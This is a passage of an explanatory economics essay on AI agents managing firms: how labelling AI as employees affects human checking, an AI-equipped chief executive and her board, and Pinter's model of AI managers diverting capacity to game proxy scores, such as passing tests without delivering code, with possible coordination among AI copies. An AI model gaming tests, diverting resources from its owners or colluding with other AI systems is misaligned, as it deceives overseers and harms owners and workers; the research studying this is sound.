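Some firms now give AI systems names and job titles, which could affect how carefully people check their work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23 per cent said their firm listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that the managers came from the United States, Canada and the European Union.

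About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in human resources received job descriptions, and those in finance received budgets. They had 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three groups, which were told that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Both ALEX-3 and Alex reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart. The documents were the same in all three groups. In total, 813 managers completed the task and passed an attention check.

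On average, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Differences did appear among managers whose firms already had AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in those firms | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a further review when asking could cost money | 50% | +22 points |
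| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes a July 2026 version of the paper, reports that error detection fell by about 16 per cent. In the March draft, that percentage is the fall in the accuracy score, which also counts false alarms. The shift in responsibility fits a remark Krass relays from a manager, who said that when something goes wrong at the firm, people ask why Kevin, one of its agents, made a mistake.

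Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road". According to the draft, asking was also often the right decision. Managers earned money for requesting a review if they had found fewer than half the errors and lost money for requesting one otherwise, and most had found fewer than half. In firms with AI agents on the organizational chart, the "AI employee" label made these requests match managers' actual performance more closely.

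These results need repeating before a firm relies on them. If the 23 per cent share held among those who finished, the important subgroup had only about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Firms choose whether to put AI agents on their charts, so some other feature of those firms could be the cause, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they looked at company size, industry and use of AI. Across the whole sample, accuracy was almost identical for the human and the AI tool, although Krass and HCAMag both say managers were most careful with the human employee's work.

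Poor checking can also be a rational choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a model in which very small differences in workers' ability to check lead to large differences in behaviour. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 of every 100 documents, each error that gets through is a loss of 50 to the reviewer, and checking a document takes time and effort the reviewer values at 3. A reviewer who catches 61 per cent of errors saves 3.05 per document on average, so checking is worthwhile. One who catches 59 per cent saves only 2.95 and stops checking. The first reviewer lets through about 4 errors per 100 documents, and the second lets through all 10. Making checks slightly quicker or easier would fix this case better than urging the second reviewer to be more careful.

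### What the board hears

Directors also learn about a firm from what its chief executive tells them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a human chief executive who can consult an AI in private. She finds a possible deal and can ask the board for help if she cannot assess it herself. Asking suggests that she is less able, which makes the board more likely to replace her. Owners in the model therefore do best with a fairly friendly board, which sometimes keeps a chief executive even when someone better is available.

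The deal's difficulty and the chief executive's knowledge are both random numbers between 0 and 1. She can assess the deal correctly if her knowledge is at least as great as its difficulty, which happens half the time. An AI with knowledge of 0.6 could correctly assess 36 per cent of the deals that she cannot. If she takes only the rest to the board, the directors hear of 32 deals in every 100 instead of 50.

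Owners respond by making the board even friendlier, so that the executive will keep sharing the problems the AI cannot solve. Her job becomes safer but her pay falls, so she is no better off. The firm loses value because the board replaces fewer weak executives. An AI that improves her own skills also leads to a friendlier board and lower pay, but it makes the firm more valuable, so the total effect on the firm's value can be positive or negative. Giving the directors AI as well partly offsets the shift toward a friendlier board, but reversing it would require AI to help them considerably more than it helps her.

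These results depend on the firm in the model being unable to prevent the chief executive from using AI or to see when she does. If the firm could see her questions to the AI, it would recover some of the lost information, but she might then hesitate to ask the AI for the same reason she hesitates to ask the board.

Ferreira and Li also assume that AI cannot do the chief executive's whole job. If an AI manager took over the whole job, the board could lose even more information. A human chief executive asks for help because she needs it, and the directors learn something about the firm and about her from each request. An AI manager that seldom needed advice would make few requests, and one that expected the board to replace it for asking might make none. The directors would then have to decide what to ask about, with little to guide them except the manager's own reports.

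## How market prices restrain an AI manager

An owner who sees very little may still have some protection, because an AI manager that diverts computing capacity gives up profit, which matters to it if it cares about profit at all. Market prices can raise or lower the amount of profit it gives up. Pinter studies how far prices alone can limit diversion when AI managers run every firm in an economy. His paper, dated November 2026, presents a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, so it can show how the forces work but not how strong they are in real firms.

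### The manager's choice

All firms in the model are identical, and each has computing capacity A. The AI manager puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, so A = a + b. In Pinter's running example, the firms make software. The useful work is writing code the firm can sell, and the unauthorised task is passing performance tests without delivering that code.

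The manager chooses b to maximise

m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b).

- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit, which depends on how much capacity is left for useful work.
- f(b) is the proxy score, which the manager values and the owner does not.
- X is total diversion across all firms.
- m(X) is the fraction of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible common loss. Without that risk, m is 1.

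The proxy score has the form

f(b) = ψ × log(1 + b/b0).

The weight ψ measures how strongly the manager values the score compared with profit, and b0 sets how quickly the score becomes harder to raise. If b0 is 0.1, raising the logarithm from 0 to 1 takes 0.17 units of capacity, and raising it from 1 to 2 takes another 0.47.

Now let the manager divert slightly more. The score rises at the rate ψ/(b0 + b), which is the derivative of f. Expected profit falls at the rate m × Π_a, where Π_a is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The manager keeps diverting as long as the first rate is higher than the second. It stops when

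m × Π_a = ψ/(b0 + b).

### How wages come into it

Firms produce output y from labour L and useful capacity a:

y = z × L^ℓ × a^γ

Here z is productivity, and the exponents ℓ and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If γ is 0.2, a 1 per cent increase in useful capacity raises output by about 0.2 per cent. The owner hires workers after the manager has divided up the capacity.

Suppose AI managers everywhere begin to divert more AI capacity from useful work. A software engineer with less useful AI help produces less, so firms want fewer engineers at the old wage. The model has a fixed number of workers, so the wage falls until firms want to hire them all. Each unit of capacity still in useful work now has more labour to go with it, at a lower wage, so it earns more. The manager therefore gives up more profit by diverting another unit.

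After wages adjust, the economy's output is Y = T × a^γ, where T combines productivity and the size of the workforce. The profit from one more unit of useful capacity is

Π_a = γ × Y/a = γ × T × a^(γ − 1).

Since γ is less than 1, Π_a rises as a falls.

Wages account for only a small part of this rise in Π_a. Let ℓ be 0.4 and γ be 0.2, and suppose all managers cut useful work by half. If wages are fixed, Π_a rises by 59 per cent because useful capacity is scarcer. If wages can fall, they drop by 13 per cent and Π_a rises by 74 per cent. Wages hardly matter when diversion is low. With ψ = 0.023, b0 = 0.1, A = T = 1 and no common risk, managers divert 1.37 per cent of capacity if wages can fall and 1.39 per cent if they can't.

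Wages do not help a single owner restrain a disloyal manager, because one firm is too small to move the wage. They restrain managers only when many divert at once. Workers then pay for part of the restraint, because their wages fall in proportion to output.

### When every firm can lose at once

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter assumes that a common loss becomes likelier as total diversion grows, with probability

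q = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. This formula follows if harmful incidents occur at random, at a rate proportional to X, and each has the same chance of spreading. AI agents can harm outside companies directly, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and shared software can spread damage that nobody intended. Pinter cites a study of the faulty CrowdStrike update, which detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals.

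If the loss occurs, people keep a fraction ρ of output. The fraction they expect to keep is therefore

m = 1 − q + ρq.

The common loss reduces profit but not the proxy score. A coding agent that passes a test today keeps the credit even if the firm's income collapses later. A higher risk of loss therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with diversion, so managers divert more, which raises the risk further.

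Pinter illustrates this with A = T = 1, ℓ = 0.4, γ = 0.2, b0 = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. The manager's condition becomes

0.2 × m × a^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + b).

Since all firms are the same size and their total mass is 1, X equals b. Three levels of diversion satisfy the condition: about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87. The first is easy to check by hand:

- a = 1 − 0.03 = 0.97
- q = 1 − exp(−5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.14
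- m = 1 − 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.14 ≈ 0.86
- Left side: 0.2 × 0.86 × 0.97^(−0.8) ≈ 0.177
- Right side: 0.023/0.13 ≈ 0.177

The three outcomes are very different for people:

| Diversion | Chance of common loss | Output before any loss | Output people keep on average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The managers have the same objective in all three rows but expect different amounts of diversion from one another. If they all expect 25 per cent, the condition leads them to divert about 22 per cent. Using 22 per cent as the next expectation gives a lower figure again, and the process ends at 3 per cent. If they all expect 45 per cent, they divert about 49 per cent, and repeating the calculation leads to 87 per cent. The middle outcome, 35 per cent, separates the starting expectations that lead to 3 per cent from those that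 lead to 87 per cent. Pinter uses this updating rule to test which outcomes survive small errors, and he does not claim that a real economy would move this way.

Common risk makes a difference even in the best outcome, where it raises diversion from 1.4 per cent to 3 per cent. But the example assumes a very fragile economy. With ξ = 5, diverting a tenth of all capacity creates a 39 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of output. Pinter proves that there can be only one outcome if

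ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b0)/(4(1 − γ)) < 1.

The left side is 1.7 in the example. With the other values unchanged, any ξ below about 2.9 would guarantee a single outcome.

### A private objective that does no harm

A manager with a private objective may still divert nothing. The first unit of diversion raises the score at the rate ψ/b0. If no other manager diverts, there is no common risk, and that unit would have earned profit at the rate γTA^(γ − 1). Diverting nothing is therefore an equilibrium when

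ψ ≤ γ × T × b0 × A^(γ − 1).

In the example the limit is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Below it, the manager would like a higher score but has more profitable things to do with the capacity. Managers who expect heavy diversion from others may still divert, because the common risk reduces what useful work is worth. Pinter finds these ranges:

| Weight on the score, ψ | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.0167 | No diversion |
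| About 0.0167 to 0.02 | No diversion, or one of two positive levels |
| 0.02 to about 0.0272 | Low, middle or high diversion |
| Above about 0.0272 | High diversion only |

Near the top of the third range, the low outcome is about 15 per cent. If ψ rises slightly further, that outcome disappears and only the high one, about 90 per cent, remains. A minor change in how a developer trains its models could therefore have a very large effect. Reversing the rise in ψ would make the low outcome possible again, but the high one would remain possible until ψ fell below 0.0167.

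Good conduct is also weak evidence of a good objective. A manager with ψ = 0.018 might divert nothing for years. If productivity then fell by 15 per cent, the limit would drop to 0.017 and diverting nothing would no longer be an equilibrium. An owner who saw the change might blame a new fault in the system, although its objective had not changed.

### When AI takes over more of the work

It might seem that automation would remove the restraint from wages, since labour matters less to production. In another version of the model, ℓ is the share of tasks that still need people and γ is 1 − ℓ. Pinter lowers ℓ while holding computing capacity, the number of workers, b0 = 0.1, ψ = 0.08, ξ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 fixed:

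| Labour share | Diversion | Output | Wage | Chance of common loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.65 | 11.4% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.60 | 8.6% | 103.2 | 95.3 | 4.2% |
| 0.55 | 6.6% | 105.4 | 89.2 | 3.2% |

Diversion falls by almost half, even though wages respond less to it, because useful AI work is worth more when the AI can do more of the tasks that produce output. One more unit of useful capacity earns about 28 per cent more profit in the last row than in the first, so the manager gives up that much more profit by diverting it.

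Workers who own no shares are still worse off, even though the AI managers have become more useful and the economy safer. Workers receive 55 per cent of output instead of 65 per cent, and output grows by only about 5 per cent, so wages fall by 11 per cent. Owners' income rises by about 35 per cent.

The result assumes that the manager's interest in the score stays the same as its work expands. That may be too optimistic, since a system that handles more tasks will probably come across more measures it can game. If ψ rose from 0.08 to about 0.106, diversion in the last row would return to 11.4 per cent. Owners might also respond to automation by installing more capacity, and the manager would divert some of the addition.

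### One controller for many firms

So far each manager has been too small to affect wages or the common risk. But several firms might buy their AI managers from one provider that coordinates what they all do. Pinter models a common controller that serves a share α of all firms and values the sum of their profits and proxy scores. Its condition is

ψ/(b0 + b) = m × Π_a × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ],

where e measures how quickly the expected fraction of profit kept falls as diversion rises.

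The term −ℓα comes from wages. When the controller diverts capacity at many firms, wages fall, and its clients' savings on labour offset part of their lost profit, so the controller diverts more. The last term comes from the common risk. Independent managers ignore the danger their own diversion creates because each adds almost nothing to the total. A large controller's diversion puts its own clients' profits at risk, which gives it a reason to divert less. As α approaches zero, both terms vanish and the condition becomes the same as for independent managers.

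Which effect is larger depends on how sensitive the common risk is to diversion. Solving the condition with Pinter's values for this exercise (ψ = 0.12 and ρ = 0.5, with A, T, ℓ, γ and b0 as in the example with three outcomes) and two illustrative values of ξ gives:

| | Independent managers | One controller for all firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| No common risk (ξ = 0) | 33% diverted | 49% diverted |
| Some common risk (ξ = 1) | 38% diverted | 24% diverted |

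The savings on wages are a transfer from workers to owners. They add nothing to people's total income, which falls as output falls. If a provider reports higher profits for its clients, those profits may therefore have come at the expense of the clients' staff.

Copies of one AI system that manage different firms become a common controller when they choose together and allow for their combined effect. If each copy considers only its own firm, the copies act like independent managers, even though they all choose the same diversion. The cartels in the vending simulations suggest that AI managers might be able to coordinate in this way without a common provider.

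### Asking language models for the numbers

Nobody has measured ψ, ξ or ρ in real firms. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, collecting three responses from each. The scenario was 10,000 identical British software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours a year. Pinter asked how strongly the agents would value the proxy reward, and most responses expressed this as the share of capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk. He defined a common loss as one that destroys at least 5 per cent of output, and asked how likely such a loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity and how much income people would keep if it happened.

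| Model | Diversion without common risk | Chance of loss at 10% diversion | Share of income kept | Resulting chance of loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1–2% | 1–2% | 0.88–0.90 | 0.1–0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4–6.5% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.82–0.88 | 0.9–1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 2% | 0.5–1% | 0.80–0.85 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5–6% | 0.8–2% | 0.82–0.88 | 0.4–1.2% |

The last column comes from putting the answers into the model. Each of the twelve sets of central answers gives a single outcome, with diversion between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These economies are far less fragile than the example with three outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of loss at 10 per cent diversion corresponds to ξ = −log(0.99)/0.1, or about 0.1, compared with 5 in the example.

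The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and two of the more pessimistic ones imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter then combined values from within the ranges in one GPT response and found three possible outcomes. No model had proposed that combination, and the exercise doesn't show how likely it is.

These figures are based on estimates by language models, which had no records of diversion to consult and were not allowed to browse the internet. The results show little diversion mainly because the language models' answers implied little, since the economic model adds only the small effect of common risk. Answers from Gemini and Grok imply at least twice as much diversion as those from Claude and GPT. Twelve responses from four language models are much less informative than responses from twelve independent experts would be, and the language models may misjudge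 systems like themselves.

Some responses counted only cheating on tests inside a firm as diversion, while others counted interference with shared systems. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions. He meant each response to come from a fresh chat, but some later ones refer to earlier messages about file access. A few answers contradicted themselves, so he had to choose which part to use. In one Grok response, that choice changed the calculated diversion from 4.1 to 5.0 per cent. He also set b0 and γ himself, although the twelve central answers give a single outcome across the alternative values he tried.

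### What has to be true for prices to help

Prices can restrain only a manager that cares about profit. Pinter suggests that an AI manager might care because the firm's revenue pays for its computing budget. Halving the weight it gives to profit has the same effect as doubling ψ. In the example, that raises ψ from 0.023 to 0.046, well above the limit of 0.0272, and the only remaining outcome is diversion of about 95 per cent. A manager that cared only about its score would divert everything and ignore wages.

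The manager must also know what useful work is worth, including what labour costs. Soltes and Jung's vending agents responded to the cost of reasoning, but they were instructed to maximise profit. A manager with a private objective might respond less.

In the basic model, firms can produce nothing without useful AI work, so the last unit of it is extremely valuable and diversion never reaches 100 per cent. A firm that could operate with people alone would lose this safeguard.

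Pinter assumes that the owner knows the manager's objective but cannot enforce how it uses capacity. Most real owners know much less, though the restraint on diversion may not depend heavily on this knowledge. In a variation, owners hire workers before the manager divides up the capacity. With capacity fixed, the possible levels of diversion are the same as before, because the manager has the full workforce in both cases and another unit of useful capacity produces just as much. By the same reasoning, owners who failed to notice any diversion would pay wages that were too high, but they would not give the manager a new reason to divert. They would still be at a disadvantage when deciding how much capacity to buy or whether to replace the manager.

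Wages fall in the model because labour and AI are complements, so more of one makes the other more productive. If an hour of AI work instead replaced an hour of human work, firms would want more workers when AI managers diverted capacity, and wages might rise. Useful AI work could still become more valuable, because it would replace labour that had become more expensive. If people and AI are interchangeable and every extra hour adds the same amount to output, the wage and the return to useful work stay the same however much managers divert, and the restraint disappears.

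The restraint from market prices also depends on wages being free to adjust. Minimum wages or long contracts could turn a fall in labour demand into unemployment, and workers in a single industry might leave for jobs elsewhere. In either case, the result is closer to the fixed-wage calculation, in which halving useful work raised its return by 59 per cent rather than 74.

The danger of having several outcomes depends on whether the proxy score survives the common loss. If the loss reduced the score and profit in the same proportion, common risk would no longer affect the manager's choice. In the example with three outcomes, diversion would then settle at about 1.4 per cent, which would still leave a 6.6 per cent chance of a common loss. A score from a test the manager has already passed would probably survive the loss, but one that required years of access to working computers might not.

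### An earlier model with human managers

Legros and Newman (2013), in *A Price Theory of Vertical and Lateral Integration*, challenge an assumption economists have often made, that conflicts inside firms need not matter to an industry as a whole because competition removes badly run firms. Pinter calls their model the closest to his own account of prices.

In one model, making a product takes two suppliers, such as a chip maker and a computer maker. Each supplier's manager makes a decision that a contract cannot specify. The decisions are x and y, both between 0 and 1. The product succeeds with probability 1 − (x − y)², so success is most likely when the decisions match. But the first manager prefers x = 1 and bears a private cost of (1 − x)², while the second prefers y = 0 and bears a private cost of y². The managers can keep their firms separate or sell their assets to a headquarters that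 imposes a compromise.

Suppose a successful product sells for P and the second manager receives everything left after the first has covered any costs. If the suppliers stay separate, the first manager has no stake in the sale and picks x = 1. The second manager's best reply is y = P/(1 + P), which leaves an expected payoff of P²/(1 + P). If they merge and the headquarters breaks even, both decisions are 1/2 and the private costs add up to 1/2, leaving P − 1/2. Merging is better when P is greater than 1:

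| Price | Payoff if separate | Payoff if merged | Chance of success if separate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 89% |

A high price makes success valuable enough for the managers to accept decisions they dislike. The fall in wages affects Pinter's AI managers similarly, because it makes useful work more valuable relative to the score. Legros and Newman also find that managers with only a small stake in the revenue give too much weight to their private costs and merge too rarely, which harms consumers. An AI manager that gives profit little weight is in a similar position.

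An effect in their model could also limit the benefit of fixing individual AI managers. When some firms become more productive, the market price falls. Other firms may respond by staying separate and producing less, so the industry's output may hardly change. In Pinter's economy, firms that stopped their managers from diverting capacity would hire more workers and push up wages. Useful work would then be less profitable at other firms, and their managers would divert more.

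Some evidence supports the older theory. Legros and Newman cite Forbes and Lederman's finding that major airlines were most likely to own local carriers where routes were most valuable. Hortaçsu and Syverson found that concrete producers with the same technology made different choices about merging, which also fits the model. This evidence concerns human managers and company ownership, so it supports Pinter's claims only indirectly. In *A price theory of vertical and lateral integration under productivity heterogeneity* (2022), however, a higher price can lead to more or fewer mergers, depending on how it changes the division of gains within the enterprise.

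Researchers could test the theory on airlines because airline ownership is easy to look up. Pinter proposes estimating his model from data on how much capacity AI managers divert and how they respond to reward rules and market prices. Data on diversion will be much harder to get than data on ownership.

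## When the AI manager weighs growth and workers differently

The AI managers in Pinter's model put a score of their own ahead of profit. An AI manager that cared only about people could still make choices that most of them would reject, for example by giving more weight than they do to future generations or less to the worst off. Retraining it to be less selfish would not help, because these choices do not come from selfishness.

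### Ranking outcomes for a whole society

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society by weighing the wellbeing of its members. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out a general one. Their paper is mainly about the danger that AI takes over humanity's decisions, but the function applies just as well to AI managers that control a country's firms. The AI chooses the path of consumption that maximises

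∫ N(t)^ν × e^(−ρt) × u(E(t)) × M(t) dt,

where E(t) = [c₁(t)^μ + … + c_N(t)^μ]^(1/μ).

- c₁(t), c₂(t) and so on are what each person consumes at time t, and N(t) is the number of people.
- u turns consumption into wellbeing.
- μ, which is at most 1, measures concern about inequality. The lower it is, the more the people with least count.
- ν, between 0 and 1, measures how much the number of people counts.
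- ρ is the discount rate, the speed at which wellbeing loses weight as it moves into the future.
- M(t) is the probability that humanity survives until time t. For ordinary business decisions it is close enough to 1 to leave out.

A two-person example shows what μ does. Plan A gives one person consumption of 90 and the other 10, while plan B gives each person 40. The table shows the sum inside E divided by the number of people, so the results are on the same scale as consumption.

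| μ | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | A |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| Close to 0 | 30 | 40 | B |
| −1 | 18 | 40 | B |
| Towards −∞ | 10 | 40 | B |

The best-known welfare functions are extreme cases. With μ = 1 and ν = 1, the AI's objective is the sum of everybody's wellbeing, as Jeremy Bentham proposed. With μ = 1 and ν = 0, the objective is average wellbeing, which Growiec and Prettner name after John Stuart Mill. If μ falls without limit and ν = 0, only the worst-off person counts, as in the last row, and they associate this case with John Rawls.

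The choice of ν matters when a decision changes how many people there are. Suppose 100 people could each have a wellbeing of 10, or 300 people could each have 4. Bentham's rule favours the larger population because its total wellbeing is 1,200 rather than 1,000, while the average rule favours the smaller one because its average is 10 rather than 4. Growiec and Prettner point out that a powerful AI following either rule could produce terrible outcomes. Bentham's rule can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and the average rule gives the AI a reason to keep numbers down, by anything from birth control to killing. A milder version of this problem could arise in a single firm, where an AI manager that maximised the average wellbeing of its current staff could raise the average by dismissing the unhappiest.

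The formula as printed does not fully separate inequality from population. It adds up consumption without dividing by the number of people, so with μ = 0.5, sharing the same total among twice as many people doubles E even when ν is zero. The table divides by the number of people, which removes the problem.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that an AI's values will certainly differ from some people's and could be far from the average. So even an AI that sincerely pursued human welfare could make many people worse off.

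### A more patient manager

Growiec and Prettner try discount rates between 0.2 and 5 per cent a year. At the lowest rate, wellbeing 50 years from now counts for 90 per cent as much as wellbeing today, and at the highest it counts for 8 per cent. Population growth can make an AI more patient than its discount rate suggests. If the AI counts each person's wellbeing in full and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 2 per cent has the same effect as one of 1 per cent with a constant population.

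A simple economy shows how much patience can matter. Suppose AI managers make all the investment decisions and the population is constant. Capital k produces output y = k^0.4 and lasts one period, so the next period's capital is whatever people do not consume in this one. Wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, and β is the weight on the next period's wellbeing relative to this period's. The managers maximise

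log c₀ + β log c₁ + β² log c₂ + …

Investing one more unit reduces wellbeing today by 1/c₀. It adds 0.4 × y₁/k₁ to the next period's output, and each unit of that is worth β/c₁. At the best level of investment the two are equal:

1/c₀ = β × 0.4 × (y₁/k₁)/c₁.

If the managers always save a share s of output, then k₁ = s × y₀, c₀ = (1 − s) × y₀ and c₁ = (1 − s) × y₁. Putting these into the condition cancels everything except

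s = 0.4β.

If people had a β of 0.6 and the AI managers had one of 0.95, people would save 24 per cent of output and the managers would save 38 per cent. These values of β are illustrative, but if a period lasts 25 years, they correspond to discount rates of about 2 and 0.2 per cent a year, both within Growiec and Prettner's range.

Before the managers take over, output is steady at 100 and consumption at 76. Then saving rises to 38 per cent:

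| Period | Output | Consumption | Change in consumption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Takeover | 100 | 62.0 | −18% |
| Next | 120 | 74.5 | −2% |
| Third | 129 | 80.2 | +6% |
| Fourth | 133 | 82.6 | +9% |
| Long run | 136 | 84.2 | +11% |

People who live only in the first two periods lose, and everyone born later gains. The whole change is as bad as losing 5.7 per cent of consumption in every period when judged by people's own β, but as good as gaining 8.1 per cent when judged by the managers' β. Someone with a β of about 0.77 would be indifferent.

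The managers would eventually reach the same saving rate, 38 per cent, even if consumption affected wellbeing differently. If wellbeing levelled off faster as people got richer, the managers would approach that rate more gradually, because a sudden drop in consumption would hurt more.

No amount of patience justifies saving more than 40 per cent in the long run, because beyond that point extra saving lowers even long-run consumption. At 60 per cent, people would consume less in every period than they did at 24 per cent. AI managers that saved so much would be treating growth as a proxy score rather than as a way to benefit future people.

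It is harder to say whether 24 or 38 per cent is right. Growiec and Prettner note that people's discount rates can reflect short-sightedness, limited reasoning, fear of death or extinction, and views about fairness between generations. An AI manager that corrected for short-sightedness might benefit people. But someone who discounts the future because they may not live to see it is not making a mistake, and ignoring that reason does not make a manager wiser than they are. The unborn have no say in the choice of 0.6, but 0.95 makes people give up almost a fifth of their consumption for descendants who will be richer than they are. Better forecasts could improve estimates of what the descendants would gain, but would not settle how much that gain should count.

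If only one firm has a very patient manager, a shareholder who wants money sooner can sell some shares to somebody willing to wait. Selling shares doesn't help people as a whole when every firm invests more, because somebody has to consume less to make the investment possible.

### Who pays for growth

Total consumption does not show how much workers and owners each give up. In this economy, competitive firms would pay 60 per cent of output in wages. Suppose workers spend everything they earn and owners do all the saving. Before the takeover, owners receive the other 40 per cent of output, of which they save 24 points and consume 16. The managers could fund the extra investment by cutting owners' consumption, or by holding down wages while owners still consume 16 per cent of output.

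| | Before | At takeover | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **If owners pay:** workers consume | 60 | 60 | 81.5 |
| Owners consume | 16 | 2 | 2.7 |
| **If workers pay:** workers consume | 60 | 46 | 62.5 |
| Owners consume | 16 | 16 | 21.7 |

If owners pay, workers lose nothing and their wages eventually rise by 36 per cent, but the owners would probably try to replace the managers long before then. If workers pay, they are worse off for three periods and end up only 4 per cent ahead, while owners never lose and eventually gain 36 per cent.

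Two AI managers with the same patience could therefore treat workers very differently. To predict a manager's behavior, an owner needs to measure how it weighs different groups as well as how it weighs the future.

### What language models choose

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tried to measure the first of these. They gave 1,000 invented business problems to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each problem offered two to five options for the wage, the price and quantity of the product, or spending on something that benefits society. They also gave the model each option's dollar value to shareholders, employees, consumers and society.

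One problem concerned the hourly wage:

| Wage | Shareholders | Employees |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $7.07 | $2,029 | $446 |
| $8.03 | $1,564 | $912 |
| $8.19 | $1,486 | $989 |
| $11.32 | −$31 | $2,507 |

Consumers and society got the same amount at every wage. Apart from rounding, each extra dollar for employees came from shareholders, so a manager that tried only to maximize the total would have had no reason to prefer any of the four options.

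Foster and Rawski estimated the weights that best explained the model's choices. Their formula is like E in the welfare function, but each group has its own weight. They first gave the model no information about the type of firm. Then they used prompts that described a firm devoted to profit, to equal treatment of all four groups, or to everyone except shareholders. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each type of firm by training it further on 10,000 problems. Each problem came with one answer that followed the desired weights and one that did not.

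| Type of firm | Method | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None given | None | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit | Prompt | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Profit | Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal treatment | Prompt | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Equal treatment | Fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Non-profit | Prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
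| Non-profit | Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Without instructions, the model put 72 per cent of the weight on the people inside the firm. Its equivalent of μ was 0.79, which is close enough to 1 for a small difference in weights to have a large effect. In the wage problem, $8.19 is the best of the four options under these weights. If a manager with the same weights could choose any wage, it would give employees about 64 per cent of the $2,475 at stake.

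The profit prompt reduced the weight on consumers and society almost to nothing but barely changed the weight on employees. In slides about the project, Foster and Rawski show the model choosing what it called "a more balanced approach" over the most profitable option. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for all three types of firm, but the copy trained only for profit still put 27 per cent of the weight on employees, and the non-profit copy put 14 per cent on shareholders although the target was zero.

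These weights may not all reflect preferences. The method in the paper assumes a fixed amount of random error, so a model that often misread the figures could appear to care about employees. Shareholders also lose money under some options, and the formula has no ordinary value for a loss, so the estimates depend on how the analysis handles those cases. The instructions were supposed to be neutral, but the wage problem above, one of those used to measure the model's own preferences, gave the model the goal of balancing the interests of different groups.

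Fine-tuning also changed the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. On a five-point scale, the non-profit copy's agreement that it would like to live in an expensive, high-class neighbourhood rose from 1.06 to 3.73. It also became much less likely to reject flattery as a way to get a raise. Training it to serve employees, customers and society apparently made it sound more materialistic. A questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model would run a firm, but this is another reason to test a retrained manager on more than the task it was trained for.

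The experiment made the manager's job unusually easy by putting a dollar value on every group's gains, whereas the owner in the earlier warehouse example could not measure safety at all. The model also did not have to decide whom to dismiss, although some options reduced output and therefore hours of work.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A February 2026 version of the paper covers models released between May 2024 and November 2025. In one test, a model assigns tasks to workers over many rounds and must trade efficiency against equality. Another test measures how it trades money now against money later. Each test scores the trade-off, the consistency of the model's choices, and its ability to do a similar task with only one goal. The last two scores show whether to take the first seriously, which addresses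 a weakness in Foster and Rawski's experiment, where incompetence can look like a preference.

Most of the recent models scored well on both checks. Fish and colleagues also ran the patience test with 36 different wordings and found that the wording made little difference. Patience may therefore be a fairly stable feature of a model, which the owner gets whether or not they want it. Models that preferred equality in the task test also tended to favour the Democratic Party in two separate evaluations of political bias. An AI manager bought to draw up rotas could therefore also have a preference about redistribution.

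Newer models are also much better at finding out what workers want. In another of Fish and colleagues' tests, a model had to match workers to tasks without knowing their preferences. After each attempt, it learned of at least one worker and task that would have suited each other better than their current matches. On the hardest version, GPT-5 scored 90.5 out of 100, while GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 3.2. If a manager like GPT-5 gives people work they dislike, failure to work out their preferences is a less likely explanation.

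### Whose welfare should count

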